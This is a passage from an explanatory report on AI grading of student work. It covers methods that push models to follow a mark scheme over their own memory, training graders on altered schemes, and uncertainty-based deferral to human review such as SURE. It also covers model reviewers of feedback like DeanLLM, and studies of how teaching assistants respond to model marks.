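| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 |
| Fine-tuning that includes altered passages (KAFT) | 69.2 | 6.9 |
| ParamMute, suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| ParamMute, fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| ParamMute, both | 69.5 | 6.2 |

Suppression or fine-tuning alone did nearly as well as the two together. Suppressing more networks helped only up to a point, and with ten suppressed, the model became much worse at using the passage.

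The second method can push a model towards either the prompt or its memory. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) worked on attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Earlier research had divided influential heads into those that favour memory and those that favour the prompt, but they found that a head's role could change. They picked the four heads that seemed to favour the prompt most when a single sentence contradicted the model. When the model was given a paragraph of false evidence instead, two of the four favoured memory.

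JuICE ("Just Run Twice") doesn't require retraining the model. It uses only attention heads whose effect stays the same across different kinds of conflict, and it needs just four examples to find them. It runs the model once and saves the outputs of these heads. It then runs the model again and adds copies of the saved outputs, scaled to strengthen or weaken each head.

JuICE raised Gemma 2B's accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4% when the model was supposed to rely on its memory despite paragraphs of false evidence. It also raised Llama 3 8B's average over five tests of relying on the prompt from 43.4% to 66.8%, though much of that gain came from a test of finishing proverbs in an unfamiliar way. On the question-answering test with swapped answers, Llama 3 followed the passage 18.5% of the time without JuICE and only 35.3% with it.

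Marking would be a harder test for both methods, because a grader needs its memory to recognise paraphrases. Turning memory down for the whole task might help the grader accept the mark scheme's definition of oxidation but make it worse at recognising that definition in a student's own words.

### Training on cases where the rubric and the model disagree

A more selective approach is to train the grader on cases where it must follow the reference over its own belief to reach the right verdict. Lee and colleagues suggest this after their swapped-reference experiment, but they did not try it.

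Results from question answering are somewhat encouraging. KAFT, which trains on passages with altered facts, raised the share of answers that followed a false passage from 26.2% to 82.0% in one of ParamMute's tests. *MetaRubric* (2026) applies a similar idea to training with rubric-based rewards. It uses a language model to change one fact in a task, then update the reference answer and only the criteria that depend on that fact. Its tasks include interpreting dental images, but not marking students' work. Wu and colleagues edited real mark schemes, but only to test their graders. Nobody seems to have trained a grader of student work on mark schemes altered in this way.

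An exam board could make suitable training examples from scripts it already has. It would pair the same answer with two versions of a mark scheme, one that accepts "no air" and one that rejects it, and give each pair its own correct mark. A model could not learn these marks by memorising the examiners' usual standard, because only the scheme differs. The model might also learn to follow typing errors in the scheme, so some examples should teach it to report them.

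### Data, new questions and access to weights

Changing the model takes fairly little computing time, but the marked answers it requires are harder to get. When EDIT was trained on biology, finding and repairing the faulty steps took about nine hours of graphics-card time, and the final reinforcement learning took about two. The training used 10,159 marked answers to just 12 questions, which an exam board can supply but a teacher with 30 students cannot. Deng and colleagues say that collecting a large set of marked answers for each task is expensive and often impossible.

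Training on many questions may matter more than having many answers to each. On a Chinese collection of history, geography and physics questions, EDIT used only 715 training answers, five per question, yet raised QWK on 37 new questions from 0.760 to 0.856. The gain in biology was smaller, but that test had only two new questions.

A new syllabus is a bigger change than a new question, because the criteria change too. Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, used 500 school essays that people had marked on six critical-thinking rubrics. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four rubrics and tested it on the other two, repeating this until they had tested all six. They measured macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare levels as much weight as common ones.

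| Model | Macro F1 on new rubrics |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.222 |
| Llama, trained on other essays and other rubrics | 0.353 |
| Llama, also trained on the test essays under other rubrics | 0.431 |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 0.450 |

Training clearly carried over to new rubrics, but GPT-5 did slightly better without that training. The gain from training was mostly in using rarer levels, and the share of exactly correct marks rose only from 37.2% to 39.9%. A school that changes its rubrics often may therefore do better with a stronger model and a good prompt. If it retrains, it can replace the adapter and keep the original model, as *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) does when new exams arrive.

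Schools cannot apply ParamMute or JuICE to GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developers do not release the weights. Some developers will fine-tune certain models for customers, but they decide which models and for how long. Training may also be unnecessary for the strongest models. On Habibullah and colleagues' computer vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash with only a prompt had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35 and was significantly better than a human grader. The case for training is stronger where a school must use a small open model, for example to keep students' work on its own computers. Such a model also stays the same until the school changes it.

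## Can uncertainty checks and human review catch the remaining errors?

Better rubrics, prompts and training still leave some marks wrong. One way to catch these errors is deferral, which means passing the marks the model is uncertain about to a person. Deng and colleagues tried this on short science answers. Deferral only works if the model's uncertainty is higher when it is wrong than when it is right.

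The usual way to measure doubt is to have the model mark the same answer several times. If $n_k$ of $n$ runs give the mark $k$, the model's certainty is

$$c = \frac{\max_k n_k}{n}$$

An answer that gets half a mark in 15 of 20 runs has a certainty of 0.75. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues compare this method of repeated marking with two that need fewer runs, which use the confidence the model reports and the probability it assigns to its output. A model can also give an "indecisiveness score" with each mark, so that a person can check the answers where this score is high. Certainty values tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so a threshold that looks strict may flag very few answers.

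### Marking every answer twenty times

In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested a method called Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation (SURE). They used 46 students' answers to 130 coding exercises and open questions across five assignments in a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. Three small models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b) marked each answer 20 times. SURE takes the most common mark and flags the answer for human review if the certainty is below a threshold.

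Four of the researchers also marked the answers by hand, though one of them marked only two assignments. Korthals and colleagues counted a mark as correct if it matched the mark most of the human graders gave. Each answer received a mark from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, and the human graders agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.92).

The researchers used the first assignment to choose the threshold. For each set-up, they looked for the value that maximised

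$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of wrong marks that SURE flags, $FP$ the number of correct marks it flags, and $FN$ the number of wrong marks it misses. The median of the best thresholds, 0.7, was used for the other four assignments. The formula counts a missed error as no worse than an unnecessary check. In a real exam, a missed error can lower a student's grade, while an unnecessary check takes a teacher perhaps a minute, so a school might reasonably choose a higher threshold.

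When GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, marked each answer once on the first assignment, only 7% of students got an assignment grade within the range of the human graders' grades. With SURE and a threshold tuned for that model, 61% did, and the largest gap between a grade and that range fell from 1.9 to 0.4 points on the Dutch ten-point scale.

On the other four assignments, the estimated chance of a correct mark after human review was 78% for GPT-4.1 nano, 87% for GPT-5 nano and 89% for gpt-oss-20b. Pooling the three models' marks raised it to 93%, within the human graders' range of 91 to 95%. The pooled marks put one student's assignment grade 3.2 points outside the human range before human review, but no grade was more than 0.4 points outside it afterwards.

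The pooled models typically saved 26 to 58% of the human marking time. Single models often saved much more, in some cases over 80%, but left more errors. These figures don't include the time the models took.

### How much of the gain came from the people?

Korthals and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral, a coding model. Each model marked every answer seven times. The table shows the percentage of students whose course grade, based on the last four assignments, fell within the human range.

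| Model | One run | Most common mark | With SURE | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.9 | 78.3 | 87.0 | about 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 17.4 | 39.1 | about 85% |
| Codestral | 0 | 0 | 13.0 | about 50% |
| All three pooled | – | 23.9 | 95.7 | about 40% |

The pooled models gave the best result, putting 44 of 46 students within the human range compared with 40 for GPT-5, but people did about 60% of the marking. Before human review, pooling was much worse than using GPT-5 alone, because the two weaker models outvoted it. Their disagreement with GPT-5 exposed some of its mistakes but also sent many more answers to a person.

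Korthals and colleagues simulated the human review by replacing each flagged mark with one that a randomly chosen human grader had already given. The same graders had set the standard for a correct mark and the range for an acceptable grade, so the more answers SURE flagged, the closer the grades were bound to come to that range. The study also did not test having people re-mark the same number of randomly chosen answers, which would have shown how much the certainty measure added to the effect of having people do more of the marking.

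GPT-5's most common marks fell outside the human range for 10 of the 46 students, by up to 0.6 points. That gap is small for most students but could matter to one near the pass mark. Even so, the researchers suggest that models like GPT-5 might remove the need for human oversight entirely.

### Errors that a model makes every time

Llama's results show the main weakness of deferral, which is that a model may mark consistently because it makes the same mistakes in every run. SURE flagged few of Llama's answers, so it saved 85% of the marking time, but more than half of the students still got a course grade outside the human range.

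For example, suppose 100 students answer the oxidation question from earlier, and the mark scheme accepts "gain of oxygen". The grader is strongly biased towards defining oxidation as loss of electrons. It marks each answer 20 times, and a teacher checks any answer whose mark has a certainty below 0.7.

| Answer | Students | Correct mark | Runs that give 0 | Certainty | Checked by the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
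| "Gain of oxygen" | 40 | 1 | 19 | 0.95 | No |
| "When something melts" | 40 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | No |
| "Oxygen is involved" | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0.60 | Yes |

The teacher marks the 20 vague answers correctly. Of the 80 marks that nobody checks, 40 are wrong, and all 40 of those students wrote exactly what the mark scheme asks for. The certainty measure correctly indicates that the model would give the same marks again, but it contains no information about whether those marks follow the scheme.

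More runs would not help. If runs are independent and the model gives a particular wrong mark 90% of the time, at least 14 of 20 runs will agree on that mark in 99.8% of cases, and SURE will not flag the error. If the model is equally likely to give 0 or 1, SURE will flag the answer about 88% of the time. Repeated marking is therefore good at finding answers whose marks vary between runs, but very poor at finding a misreading that the model repeats. Gemini and Claude almost never changed their marks in the OpRaise study, so their certainty would have been close to 1 even for the essays they marked most inaccurately.

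In earlier work on the same course, Korthals and colleagues had found a consistent misreading of the rubric. It told the grader to subtract a point if the student "doesn't explicitly mention division by zero". GPT-4o often subtracted the point even when students had written some version of "you cannot divide by 0", and 45% of the answers to that question got the wrong mark. The researchers changed the rubric to ask whether the student had "somehow" explained or mentioned it. In the new study, 14% of the answers got the wrong mark. The models were different too, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement, but it removed a source of error that repeated marking could easily have missed.

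Pooling different models helps only where they make different mistakes. A code model and a general model may well disagree about messy R code, but they are less likely to disagree about the definition of oxidation, because they probably learned it from similar textbooks.

A check from outside the model can also miss errors. Korthals and colleagues describe a method by Kortemeyer and Nöhl for physics exams, which compares a model's average mark with a statistical prediction based on the question's difficulty and the student's ability. An unexpectedly low mark for a strong student would stand out. But if the model rejects the accepted answer from nearly everyone, the question may just look hard in the statistics.

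The most direct check is for a teacher to mark a few randomly chosen answers to every question, however certain the model is about them, much like the anchor essays used to correct severity. If the model has marked 45% of the answers to a question wrongly, a sample of five has a 95% chance of including at least one error. In a class of 46, five answers are about a ninth of the work. This check would do little to protect a student with an unusual answer, since it would miss an error affecting only one of the 46 students 89% of the time.

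### A second model as the reviewer

A school could also have another model check the grader's comments before students see them. Qian and colleagues designed DeanLLM, earlier called "Dean of LLM Tutors", to do this. The reviewing model reads the assignment, the student's work and the feedback, then rates the feedback on 16 points, such as clarity, usefulness and three kinds of hallucination. The system can then approve the feedback, choose the best of several versions or have a new one generated.

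The study tested the ratings but not whether asking for new feedback produces better feedback. The table shows how well different reviewers detected hallucinations that people had labelled. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, kappa and F1 figures, which are consistent with a test set of 300 yes-or-no labels, 62 of them marking hallucinations.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Hallucinations caught (of 62) | False alarms (of 238) |
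|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 80.7% | 0.115 | 5 | 1 |
| o3-pro, instructions and examples | 86.0% | 0.430 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on human labels | 81.3% | 0.362 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on labels with explanations | 63.3% | 0.237 | 46 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on both | 50.7% | 0.175 | 57 | 143 |

A reviewer that flagged nothing would have been right 79.3% of the time, so the accuracy figures greatly overstate how well the reviewers catch hallucinations. With instructions only, GPT-4.1 missed 57 of the 62 hallucinations. The version that Qian and colleagues chose as their main reviewer, which was trained on human labels, missed 37.

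Training on explanations made the reviewer model much more likely to flag problems. The people who labelled the feedback had written explanations mainly for difficult cases, especially possible hallucinations. Only 45 examples had explanations, and they may have taught the model to flag problems everywhere.

Suppose the main reviewer's rates held for whole comments and it checked 1,000 comments, of which 50 were faulty. It would catch about 20 of the faulty comments, miss 30 and raise about 76 false alarms. A false alarm is a small problem if the system only has to write a new comment, but a much bigger one if a teacher has to investigate it.

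The result for o3-pro may also be too favourable, because the people labelling hallucinations could consult labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro. They made the final decisions, but the models' answers may have influenced them. All these reviewer models date from 2025, and a newer one would probably catch more errors. It could still miss an error in a comment about electrons if it made the same mistake as the grader about what oxidation means.

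### Do people correct the model or follow it?

Korthals and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act classes AI grading as high-risk and requires human oversight. Reviewers can correct an error only if they are willing to disagree with the model, and a fluent justification could make them less willing. The simulated review in SURE could not test for this effect, because the human graders had chosen their marks without seeing the model's.

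Two studies of teaching assistants offer some indirect evidence. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied the university course on economics and computing whose prompt appeared at the start. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each independently marked the same 30 students' answers to a hard proof question with five linked parts. The table shows how often two markers chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution.

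| Part | The two assistants | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On part E, the assistants nearly always agreed with each other, while the model's marks differed from each assistant's on two-thirds of the answers. A third copy of o3-mini chose between the marks of two others, but this evidently did not prevent the disagreement, perhaps because all three copies interpreted the rubric in much the same way.

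When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The model often found real errors but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip. It sometimes penalised a proof for taking a different approach from the instructor's, despite the instruction in the prompt not to.

So the model could have helped the assistants by pointing out errors they had missed, but accepting its marks would have made the grading harsher. Nobody tested either possibility, since no one in the study graded with the model's help.

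The model's written feedback did better than its marks. Mahinpei and colleagues asked 13 other assistants from the course to rank anonymous comments alongside the option of writing their own from scratch. In the 81 rankings that included all the sources, the model's comment came first 28 times, the graduate assistant's 25, the undergraduate's 15 and writing from scratch 13. But the model's comment came last 23 times. The assistants liked the detail in the model's comments when a proof had major errors but found them wordy when the proof was mostly correct. When neither human marker had left a comment, the assistants slightly preferred to write their own (60 of 112 rankings). These rankings measure which comments the assistants preferred, not whether the comments were accurate.

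In *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays*, Lu, Mahesh and colleagues (2025) studied how five teaching assistants on an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan reacted to GPT-4o's judgements. Over 20 one-hour sessions, the assistants thought aloud as they looked at the model's feedback on essays they had already graded. For each rubric item, the system highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the item and wrote a comment.

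The assistants noticed many of the failures described in earlier sections. GPT-4o often misjudged whether students had used "demand" and "quantity demanded" correctly when the rubric did not define the terms. It rejected valid paraphrases, such as describing a fall in demand as a leftward shift of the demand curve. It could also be too generous. For an item about the change from a non-binding to a binding price floor, it accepted one student's statement that a policy set a binding minimum wage, but the assistant wanted the student to explain the difference between the two.

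The assistants said these mistakes were easy to correct because the highlights showed which sentences the judgement was supposedly based on. After two essays, one of them noticed which rubric items GPT-4o tended to get wrong and became more careful with those. This suggests that people can learn where a model is unreliable, at least when they know the course and have already formed their own view of the essay.

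The comments also made some assistants doubt their own grading. Two realised that they had overlooked rubric criteria, and one said, "I feel like I'm not catching a lot of things." One assistant had accepted "alternatives" in place of "substitutes" in one session but deducted marks for it in another, so a second opinion could have made the grading more consistent. However, Lu and colleagues did not have an independent expert decide who was right, so it is unclear whether assistants who changed their minds after reading a comment were correcting their own mistake or accepting a confidently stated mistake in the comment.

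Almost all the assistants said they would read the essay and make their own judgement before looking at the model's. This is a sensible protection against following the model, but it conflicts with their hope that the highlights would save reading time. If they read the whole essay first, they save time mainly on writing comments. If they start with the highlights, they may miss a sentence that would have changed the mark. One assistant worried about overlooking sentences that the model had not highlighted.
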